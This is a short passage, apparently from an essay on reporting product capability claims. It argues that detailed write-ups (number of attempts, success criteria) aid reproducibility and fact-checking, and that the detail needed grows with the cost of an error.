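The full version is still worth writing, even if few people read it. A competitor can use it to repeat the test, and an editor can use it to check a headline. Writing it also helps a company notice what it has left out. If the company doesn't know the number of attempts or the success criterion, it may not know enough to make the short claim either.

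In everyday conversation, a plain "can" often does no harm. Someone who tells a friend that a phone can translate menus doesn't need to give a confidence interval, because the friend can try it at the next restaurant and will lose little if it fails. A claim needs more detail when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to notice.
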